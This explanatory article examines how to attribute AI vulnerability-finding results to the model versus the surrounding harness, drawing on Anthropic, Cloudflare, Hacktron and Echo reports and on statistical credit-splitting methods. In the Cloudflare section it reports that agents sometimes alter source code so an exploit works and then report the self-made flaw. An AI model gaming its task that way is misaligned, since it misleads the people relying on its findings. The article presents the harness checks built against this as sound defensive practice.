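# How to Tell Model and Harness Contributions Apart in AI Vulnerability Finding

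## How an AI system searches for vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to crash a system, take control of it or read private data. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually receives an identifier, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,244 CVEs for 2025. The catalogue is incomplete because maintainers (the people who look after the software) sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory.

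Researchers automated parts of the search long before language models could help. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It can test a very large number of inputs, but it can miss a flaw that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. AddressSanitizer, a widely used memory-error detector, adds checks to a program when a developer compiles it. If the program then reads or writes memory out of bounds, the checks stop it and print where the fault occurred.

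A language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing and source code to produce text, including computer code. On its own it can only answer a prompt, so it cannot open a file or run a test. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take such actions in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. The harness is the program around the model that makes this possible. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI company Anthropic defines an agent harness, or scaffold, as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together.

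Writers use the term "harness" in different ways. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. A broader sense of "harness" that includes prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks is more useful for assigning credit, because any of these can change a result while the model stays the same.

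### From a target to a report

A harness can be small. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Anthropic's researchers used with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026. They put the target program and its source code in an isolated container, started Anthropic's general coding agent there and gave it a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. To divide the work among several agents, they first had the model rate each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Each agent then focused on a different file, with the most promising files examined first. A final agent judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting.

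At the other end of the scale is the harness of Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and described the machinery in two posts, *Project Glasswing* in May and *Build your own vulnerability harness* in June. It had started by pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository. By its estimate, one such session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line codebase before the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) fills up and earlier findings may drop out. So it split the work into eight stages, called Recon, Hunt, Validate, Gapfill, Dedupe, Trace, Feedback and Report, and gave most of them to separate agents with narrow jobs. Set against the steps of a search, the labour divides roughly like this:

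| Step | Cloudflare's stage | Language model | Ordinary software | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Trace, for follow-up targets | Adds repositories that use a flawed library | Keeps the map of which code depends on which | Pick the repositories, set the budget |
| Choose the code to read | Recon, Gapfill | Maps the code, writes tasks, returns to thin spots | Keeps the task queue and the coverage record | Write the prompts and the standard attack types |
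| Form a hypothesis | Hunt | Reads code and proposes a flaw | Hands out tasks to parallel agents | May supply a lead |
| Build a test input | Hunt | Writes the test | Compiles it | Supply missing tools |
| Run it | Hunt | Reads the output and tries again | Provides a sandbox and catches crashes | Supply missing machines or settings |
| Check the result | Validate, Trace | Tries to disprove the claim | Confirms that cited files exist and tests parse | May reproduce doubtful cases |
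| Remove duplicates | Dedupe | Judges whether two reports share a cause | Draws up short lists of likely matches | May compare reports by hand |
| Report | Report, Feedback | Drafts a fix, improves later tasks | Formats and files the report | Review fixes before release |

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, illustrates the middle steps. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. One number in that table meant "no owner yet". The hypothesis was that a frame with enough slices would give a real slice that number, and that the program would then write outside its memory. The test input is a video file with such a frame, and the check is whether the program crashes. Ordinary video uses only a few slices per frame. According to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed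 the flaw since 2010.

In Cloudflare's harness, most of this happens in Hunt, where around fifty agents work at once. Each receives one kind of attack and one part of the code. About ten kinds of attack are built in, and the Recon agent can invent others to suit a particular codebase. A hunting agent may compile a fragment of the program, run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off area where a crash does no harm), read the failure and revise its guess. If an agent needs something it doesn't have, such as a virtual machine with a particular operating system, it writes a request to a "wishlist", and the harness repeats the task once a person has supplied it. Agents had written to that list 25,472 times by the time of Cloudflare's June post, so even the most automated part of the search still involved people.

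Cloudflare warns that an agent will edit the source code so that its exploit works and then report the flaw it created. The harness therefore accepts a finding only with a proof of concept, which here means a test that triggers the flaw in the original code. The validating agent cannot file its own findings, which removes one reason for it to approve findings too easily. The Trace stage then determines whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. After that, a second system running a different model removes further duplicates, assesses each flaw in light of how Cloudflare runs the code, and drafts patches that a person must review.

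Carlini and colleagues rely much more on AddressSanitizer. They concentrated on memory flaws partly because this detector separates real errors from imagined ones so cleanly. It can't detect that a login page admits the wrong user. For flaws like that, the verifier, which decides whether a suspected flaw is real, has to be another test, a second model or a person.

Even a stage that keeps its name can work differently from one version to the next. In Cloudflare's May description, an agent writes the reports, while in the June description a script writes them without a model. The feedback stage sends reachable flaws back into the queue as new tasks in the May description, but rewrites queued prompts after failed validations and repeated misses in the June one. Some of these differences may be in the descriptions rather than the code. Either way, readers can compare two results from "the Cloudflare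 harness" only if they know which version produced each.

### Finding, confirming and exploiting

A suspected flaw that nobody has checked is a candidate. It becomes a confirmed finding when a working test, a reviewer or the software's maintainer shows that it is real, though these three checks apply different standards. A crash proves a memory error without proving that an attacker can reach it. A reviewer may confirm a flaw that somebody else has already reported, and the "true positive rate" in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes such duplicates, along with findings that maintainers decided not to fix. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine.

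A system can do one of these steps well and the next badly. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in the Firefox browser, and all 112 bugs that the researchers sent to Firefox were real. But when the researchers had it try to turn flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of that experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to develop exploits, more than the ability to find complex flaws, had worried them most in internal testing.

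Bajaj and colleagues describe a case in which an agent using Opus 4.6, a fuzzer and a human expert each contributed to finding or exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program happen to run in an unlucky order. The agent picked out a group of related functions and directed the fuzzer towards them, and the fuzzer produced the crash. The agent then worked out the cause from the crash report in several hours, after many failed tries. When it tried to exploit the flaw, it spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections, until the expert found a way round it using an unrelated part of the kernel. The agent completed the remaining steps, and the exploit won a $10,000 bounty from Google. Saying that Opus 4.6 "exploited the Linux kernel" would be partly true, but would leave out the fuzzer and the expert.

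### One headline, several causes

Many news headlines follow the pattern "model X found N vulnerabilities", such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Such a result has at least four causes: the model, the harness, the budget, and the people who chose the targets, built the harness and checked the output. The articles often mention the other causes further down. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) credited Claude with finding more than 500 zero-days using its "out-of-the-box" capabilities, but also reported that Anthropic had given the model debuggers and fuzzers, and that people validated every flaw.

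The budget is the easiest of the four to overlook. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a set of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

N also depends on the stage at which findings are counted. Cloudflare's discovery harness had produced 20,799 candidates by June 2026, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 misattributed or low-risk entries left 7,245 for engineers to act on. A press release could report any of these four totals as the number "found", and the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

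The model named in the headline may also change before the harness does. Cloudflare now offers customers a service built on the same harness. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the service uses GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, for reconnaissance, hunting and validation. Measurement is needed to determine how much each model finds when the harness stays fixed.

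The division of credit between model and harness became a public dispute after April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". Judging by the technical post published the same day, this claim is about what happened after the opening prompt. People still chose the projects, designed the harness and decided how many runs to pay for, and professional reviewers checked reports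 before they went to maintainers.

Outsiders could verify little of this at first. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest until they were fixed. Anthropic later reported 23,019 potential flaws in open-source projects, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. By then, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects, found with several Claude models, and knew of patches for 629.

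The security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reported that Mythos Preview had found one confirmed low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, fewer than earlier AI tools had found. R&D World quotes him calling the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Others questioned how much the findings depended on Mythos Preview, because smaller models could reportedly repeat some of them when told which code to examine.

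## What it means to credit a result to the model or the harness

An AI system needs both a model and a harness to find a flaw. Removing either one leaves no findings, or only those a fuzzer inside the harness would have made anyway. In that sense each deserves all the credit, and the question of how much of a finding "came from the model" has no useful answer.

An experiment can answer the narrower question of how results differ between two configurations, where a configuration is one model in one harness with stated settings and a stated budget. Suppose a team keeps its harness, replaces model X with model Y, and sees confirmed findings rise from 12 to 40. The replacement contributed 28 findings in that harness, on that code and at that budget. In a simpler harness, the same replacement might have contributed 8. A contribution in this sense is always the difference made by changing from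 one configuration to another. Anthropic's Firefox experiment shows such a difference because the researchers ran it with both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A count such as "thousands of zero-days" can't show a contribution without a count from a second configuration to compare it with.

### Two models in two harnesses

The smallest experiment that can measure both parts has two models and two harnesses, which makes four configurations. Statisticians have a standard formula for tables of this kind. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, apply it to AI agents:

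score = mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The mean is the average of the whole table. The main effects are the model effect, which is the difference between a model's average across all harnesses and the mean, and the harness effect, which is the difference between a harness's average across all models and the mean. The interaction is what remains of a configuration's average score after subtracting the mean and the two main effects, so it depends on the pairing. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and the average of repeated runs of the same configuration. With only one run of each configuration, the formula can't separate noise from interaction.

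In this invented example, two teams each test a weak and a strong model in both a plain and a full harness, on software with 50 known bugs.

| Invented data: bugs found out of 50 | Plain harness | Full harness | Gain from the full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, weak model | 2 | 12 | +10 |
| Table A, strong model | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Table B, weak model | 2 | 30 | +28 |
| Table B, strong model | 28 | 40 | +12 |

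The mean in table A is 16 bugs. The strong model averages 25, so its main effect is +9, and the full harness averages 26, so its main effect is +10. Adding both effects to the mean predicts 35 bugs for the strong model in the full harness. It found 40, so the interaction in that cell is +5.

The interaction is easier to express as the difference between the two gains in the last column. In table A the full harness adds 30 bugs for the strong model and 10 for the weak one, a difference of +20. In table B it adds 12 for the strong model and 28 for the weak one, a difference of −16. These differences are four times the interaction term in the formula, which spreads them over the four cells. In A the model and the harness complement each other, since each adds more when paired with the stronger version of the other. In B they partly replace each other. A could arise if the full harness supplies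 a debugger that only the strong model uses well, and B if the harness catches mistakes that the strong model would not have made.

The difference matters when choosing what to buy. In A, a team with the full harness and the weak model would find 28 more bugs by switching to the strong model, compared with 10 more in B.

How each team divides the credit for the whole improvement, from 2 bugs to 40, depends on which upgrade it counts first. If the team in A counts the model upgrade first, the model adds 8 bugs and the harness adds 30. If it counts the harness upgrade first, the harness adds 10 and the model adds 28. A model company and a harness company could each choose the order that gives its own product more credit, and both accounts would be accurate.

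The Shapley value, a rule from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, settles this by averaging each upgrade's contribution over all possible orders. In A, the harness adds 30 or 10 depending on the order, for an average of 20, and the model adds 8 or 28, for an average of 18. Together these make up the whole improvement of 38. In B, the harness adds 12 or 28 and the model adds 26 or 10, so the averages are again 20 and 18. The Shapley value therefore credits the harness with 53% of the improvement and the model with 47% in both tables, although a team that already has one upgrade would need quite different advice in each case. These percentages divide the credit fairly, but they don't show whether the two upgrades depend on each other.

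The rule also requires much more testing as causes are added. If budget and human help were included as causes, each at a low and a high level, the rule would require 16 configurations and an average over 24 orders.

Splitting the variance has a related weakness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and an analyst can divide it into parts for the model, the harness and the interaction. These parts are 39%, 49% and 12% in A, and 41%, 51% and 8% in B. The interaction gets its own percentage, but squaring removes its sign, so a reader needs the four original numbers to see which table shows complements and which shows substitutes.

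Even the four numbers need careful interpretation, because a fixed list of bugs limits how many can be found. If the gains in B simply added up, the strong model in the full harness would find 2 + 28 + 26 = 56 bugs, but the list has only 50. The limit therefore accounts for at least 6 of the 16 bugs by which the actual result falls short of 56. Whether the model and harness complement each other also depends on whether one measures additional bugs or proportional improvement. In A, the full harness adds more bugs for the strong model, but it multiplies the weak model's count by six and the strong model's by only four. For somebody who has to fix the bugs, additional bugs seem the more natural unit.

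### A grid from vulnerability research

Published grids of this kind are less tidy. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around one skill that vulnerability finding requires, working out what input will make a program reach a particular place in its code. They ran a fuzzer on real C and C++ programs and recorded each time it reached a new branch, a point where the program takes one path or another depending on a condition. An agent is given the source code and the location of one of these branches, and must write an input that makes the program take it. The agent doesn't see the fuzzer's input, which proves that a solution exists.

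The fixed part of the benchmark has 60 tasks from 16 programs, and agents attempt them in two modes. In one mode the agent can submit a trial input to a checking tool that reports roughly how close it came. In the other it works from the source code alone. Shi and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and five of those also in Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness. The pass rates for the five, in percent, were:

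| Model | Claude Code, with feedback | Terminus 2, with feedback | Claude Code, no feedback | Terminus 2, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With feedback, GLM-5.2 scores 6.7 points higher than Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code and 6.3 points higher in Terminus 2. Switching from Terminus 2 to Claude Code raises Kimi's score by 31.3 points and GLM's by 31.7. The interaction is 0.4 points, so the model and harness effects are almost additive, and here it is accurate to say that Claude Code adds about 31 points for both models.

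The pattern does not hold when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and Kimi tie at 35.0% in Claude Code, but DeepSeek leads by 17 points in Terminus 2. Someone who tested in only one harness would conclude either that the models were equal or that DeepSeek was far better, depending on which harness they used. DeepSeek also beats GLM-5.2 by 10.7 points in Terminus 2 but loses to it by 6.7 points in Claude Code, so the harness determines which of the two scores higher.

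Without feedback, GLM-5.2 leads Kimi by 18.4 points in Claude Code and by 3.3 in Terminus 2. The models, harnesses and programs are the same as before, but the interaction between model and harness has grown from 0.4 points to about 15, and the result now resembles table A. Whether the effects of a model and a harness add up therefore also depends on the particular tasks and tools.

The checking tool allows a second comparison with better data, since all seven Claude Code configurations have 60 valid trials in both modes. Shi and colleagues treat the tool as part of the task, but it belongs to the harness in the broad sense used here because the surrounding program supplies it. The tool raised the number of passes from 5 to 21 for Kimi-K2.6 and from 30 to 33 for Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the study. That looks much more like table B. A model that can already work out the input from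 the source code has less need of a tool that shows how close it is.

More activity doesn't explain the gap between harnesses. Kimi-K2.6 passed 16.7% of the feedback tasks in Kimi Code, its own vendor's harness, but only 3.7% in Terminus 2, where it made more tool calls per task (a median of 242.5 against 68) and used the checking tool more often (25.5 times against 4).

Each configuration attempted each task only once, so these results are uncertain. A rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent draws gives the 0.4-point interaction a standard error of about 10 points, so a true interaction of 15 or 20 points in either direction would also fit the data. A task-by-task comparison might narrow that range, since all the configurations faced the same tasks. The 17-point gap between DeepSeek and Kimi in Terminus 2 is harder to attribute to luck, but the exact tie in Claude Code could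 easily have been a gap of several points. The safest finding is that, with feedback, all five models did worse in Terminus 2, by between 14 and 32 points.

The pass rates are also based on different numbers of trials. Shi and colleagues leave out trials that ended without a score, and some Terminus 2 configurations have fewer than 60 valid trials. DeepSeek's 20.7% can't come from 60 trials, and Kimi's 3.7% comes from one or two passes. If the missing trials were failures of the agent, leaving them out inflates the harness's pass rate.

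Many models let the user choose how much they reason before acting, and this setting doesn't clearly belong to either the model or the harness. Shi and colleagues used each model's default, which may not mean the same thing for two models. When they varied the setting for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, its pass rate with feedback rose from 25.0% at low effort to 38.3% at high. That 13-point change is twice the gap between Kimi and GLM-5.2. Crediting it to the model, the harness or the budget is a matter of convention, so a configuration has to include its settings.

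The largest reservation is that reaching a branch is only a step towards finding a vulnerability, and a fuzzer had already reached every target. The same study includes a more realistic test, in which five models each spent 12 hours per program looking for new paths and defects in 11 programs. They found 13 distinct confirmed bugs. A preview version of Qwen3.8-Max found seven, GLM-5.2 five, Kimi-K2.6 four, DeepSeek-V4-Pro two and Qwen3.7-Max none, with some bugs counted for more than one model. DeepSeek found half as many bugs as Kimi, although the two were level on the branch-reaching task in Claude Code. But the test reports only one result per model, so the bug counts can't show how much the harness contributed.

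### Why general studies disagree

Researchers who study agents in general have asked whether the model or the harness matters more, and they have published opposite answers. Two quantities help to explain why. Harness variance is the variance of the scores that one model obtains in different harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance is the variance of the scores that different models obtain in one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang and colleagues prove that in a complete and balanced grid the interaction enters both averages in equal amount:

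harness variance = harness main effects + interaction

model variance = model main effects + interaction

Whether the model or the harness gets more credit therefore depends only on the main effects, but the ratio of their credits also depends on the interaction, which moves it closer to one.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where agents repair real bugs in open-source projects, and ran each configuration twice. The pass rates were as follows.

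| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

This result depends heavily on what was compared, because near-equal models in deliberately unequal harnesses will tend to show more variance between harnesses than between models. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored almost the same on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they built the harnesses to differ. The minimal harness keeps the whole history in view, never retries a failed tool call and checks nothing. The improved one compresses the history, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full one adds a self-check at every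 step, detects repeated loops and can return to an earlier state.

Leaving out the minimal harness, which few people would deploy, lowers the ratio of harness variance to model variance from 7.8 to about 3.3. Keeping all three harnesses and adding a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the average of the others in each harness reverses the result, making model variance about four times harness variance. Neither change alters any of the scores that Zhang and colleagues measured.

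Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They restrict their claim to long tasks and "comparable frontier models", and they say that 7.8 is not a universal figure. But if "comparable" means that the models score about the same, then choosing such models makes model variance small, and the claim is nearly true by definition. They also acknowledge that they have no test of comparability free of harness effects, since these also affect the leaderboard they used to pick the models.

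They also give a theoretical reason to expect a large harness effect. The model's only input is the text the harness gives it, so it has no information about earlier steps or errors unless the harness provides it. They infer that reliability over a long task is a property of the harness. This argument convincingly shows that a harness matters, but not that the harnesses people use differ by more than the models they use, which is the comparison the variance ratio makes.

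The interaction between model and harness in Zhang and colleagues' grid deserves more attention than the ratio. Averaged over harnesses, the three models barely differ. The main effects alone have variances of 16.7 for the harness and 0.6 for the model (in squared percentage points), so most of the reported model variance of 2.4 is interaction. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals, in which two models change order between two harnesses, among nine possible comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. In the clearest reversal, GLM-5.1 is 2.5 points behind Kimi in the improved harness and 5 points ahead in the full one.

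Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They are a separate team from the one behind SWE-Test, despite the shared surnames. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials per task. Each model ran in Terminus-2 and in its vendor's own harness (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google). They then fitted a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own baseline and adds one number for the AI model and one for the harness. The gap between the best and worst AI models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

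A ratio of ranges and a ratio of variances are different statistics, so 5.2 and 7.8 can't be set side by side. Applying the range to both studies removes that obstacle:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Harbor) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three near equals | Eight, from GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Harnesses | Three versions, minimal to full | Terminus-2 and three vendors' own |
| Tasks | 100, from one benchmark | 6,627, from 54 benchmarks |
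| Range of model effects | 1.8 points | 45.1 points |
| Range of harness effects | 10.0 points | 8.7 points |

In both studies, the best and worst harnesses differ by about 10 points. Nearly all of the difference between the studies' results comes from the models tested. One study used three almost interchangeable models, while the other included GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model that nobody would expect to match Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only the three frontier models in the Harbor data (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), the model range shrinks from 45.1 points, about five times the harness range, to 10.6 points, about 1.2 times the harness range.

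A third study fits this pattern. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in scientific tasks to the model's estimated reasoning ability and 1.5% to the harness. But the study compared three quite unequal models, one from 2024, in only two harnesses.

The Harbor analysis has another limit that its size doesn't fix. The fitted formula has no interaction term, so it assumes that each harness adds the same amount for every model that uses it. In that part of the study, each vendor's harness also ran only that vendor's models. No Claude model ran in Codex, so Codex and Claude Code can only be compared indirectly, through Terminus-2.

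Shi and colleagues' own follow-up gives some reason to doubt the assumption. They selected 82 hard tasks, called Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them once in each of two harnesses. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro were new to the study. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a gain of 8.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 4.8 points from Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4 from Gemini CLI. The six weaker models all ran in Claude Code because the study had no harness from their own vendors, and three of them did slightly worse there than in Terminus-2. This pattern resembles table A, where the elaborate harness helps the strongest model most. But only the three strongest models ran in a harness made by their own vendor, so the results can't separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of its fit with the harness. The differences also rest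 on few tasks, since each task is worth 1.2 points.

Harbor-Index and SWE-Test both ran Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 in Claude Code and in Terminus 2, and comparing their results is more revealing than either ratio. On the SWE-Test tasks with feedback, Kimi scored 31 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, and GLM scored 32 points higher. On Harbor-Index, Kimi scored 2.4 points lower in Claude Code and GLM 1.3 points lower. Those drops could be due to chance, but they are far from a gain of 30 points. The time limits may be part of the reason, since SWE-Test allowed 24 hours per task and Harbor-Index at most about three. The Harbor-Index tasks are also much more varied, and leading models had mostly failed each of them.

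The variance ratio is just as unstable within SWE-Test. For the five models that ran in both harnesses, harness variance was about 3.8 times model variance with the checking tool and about 0.8 times without it. Neither figure is precise with so few trials, but removing one tool changed which variance was larger.

General studies may be a poor guide to vulnerability finding. The Harbor evaluation included only ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the others, and CyberGym was among the eight hardest to predict. However, scores based on ten tasks would be noisy for any benchmark.

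## Swapping the model in a fixed harness

Few teams that hunt for vulnerabilities test a whole grid of models and harnesses. Most already have a harness, and when a new model comes out they put it in the old one's place and repeat the search. A comparison in which only the model changes is a model swap. If S(X, H) is the average number of confirmed findings from model X in harness H, swapping X for Y estimates

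S(Y, H) − S(X, H)

on one set of targets, with one set of settings. Because the difference includes the interaction, it may not hold in another harness. A swap tells the owner of a harness which model to run in it. The broader claim that Y is better than X at finding vulnerabilities needs more than one swap.

### Eight models and fifteen known flaws

Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, ran one of the clearest model swaps. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes how the company ran eight models, one at a time, in the harness from its products. The target was Fider, an open-source web application for collecting user feedback. Its maintainers had fixed a set of flaws that two other companies, XBOW and Aikido, had found and reported using their own AI systems. Hacktron took 15 of the fixed flaws and measured how many each model could find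 again. The agents could read code and write test scripts, but they had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answers.

| Model in Hacktron's harness | Flaws found, of 15 | Critical or high, of 7 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 7 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 6 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 6 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 4 | 46% |
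| Kimi K2.7 | 6 | 4 | 46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The weighted scores fit a scale of five points for a critical flaw, three for a high one and one for a medium one, which puts Gemini level with Sonnet despite finding two fewer flaws. Pedhapati and colleagues conclude that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by a narrow margin. DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, found as many of the serious flaws as Sonnet. But one of the three critical flaws let an attacker take over an account without logging in, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini found it.

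Fifteen flaws are too few to rank models that score close together. GPT-5.5 found three more than DeepSeek. Even in the case most favourable to GPT-5.5, where it found everything DeepSeek found plus three more, chance alone would give all three to the same model one time in four if the two were equally good. The gap of eight between GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 is much harder to explain by chance.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

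Anthropic's comparison of its own models covered far more code. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. They graded each model's worst crash at each entry point on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. The earlier models each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

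The swap more than doubled the number of simple crashes and raised the number of full-control cases from zero to ten. The gap was even wider in the Firefox exploit experiment, although that test used a stand-in that lacked the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences.

Cloudflare saw a similar division when it ran other leading models through the harness it used for Mythos Preview. It reports that they found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" and sometimes reasoned further than its engineers expected. But they would typically identify an interesting flaw, explain why it mattered and stop before combining several flaws into a working exploit. Cloudflare gives no counts, and it says a clean comparison is difficult because Mythos Preview does a different kind of work.

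The ExploitBench benchmark measures only the exploit stage. It gives each model a flawed version of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. All models use the same harness, with up to 300 turns. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could run code of its choice inside V8 for 21 of 41 flaws, and that no other model did so for any flaw in this harness.

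The case for a large advance is thus stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view, pointing out that the reports from companies with access to Mythos Preview don't necessarily imply a huge jump in detection.

### Three models on the same packages

In November 2026 the software security firm Echo published a model-swap test that drew attention because the models agreed so little. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using its own harness and the same validation process for all three models. Each model searched each package once.

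| Model | Findings that passed validation | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 25 | $303 | 198 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | $22 | 174 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | $30 | 24 minutes |

Mythos 5.1 produced the most validated findings, at about $12 each, compared with about $4 for Sol and $2 for GLM. Echo cautions that these costs reflect its own access terms.

The nine runs produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. Most of the 121 remain candidates. Echo tested only 55 findings, all of which the models had rated high or critical. Of those, 42 passed, though some flaws may be counted for more than one model. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 31 kept a high severity rating after testing. The tests were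 automated, and Echo doesn't treat a pass as confirmation from the maintainers.

### What else changes with the model

Builders adjust a harness while watching particular models work in it, so it may suit those models best. The same harness code can also behave differently with a new model. Cloudflare's hunting agents can start a second agent when they notice something outside their task, and these extra agents account for almost none to about a fifth of all tasks, depending on the model. The choice of harness can also affect how models compare. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by five flaws in Hacktron's harness, but by only two (seven to five) when each ran in its own developer's coding agent.

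Researchers can check whether a harness happens to favor one model by repeating the swap in a second harness, or by comparing the models again with each in the harness its developer recommends. ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, uses the second method. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview also led clearly in ExploitBench's shared harness, so its lead is unlikely to be due to a harness that happened to suit it.

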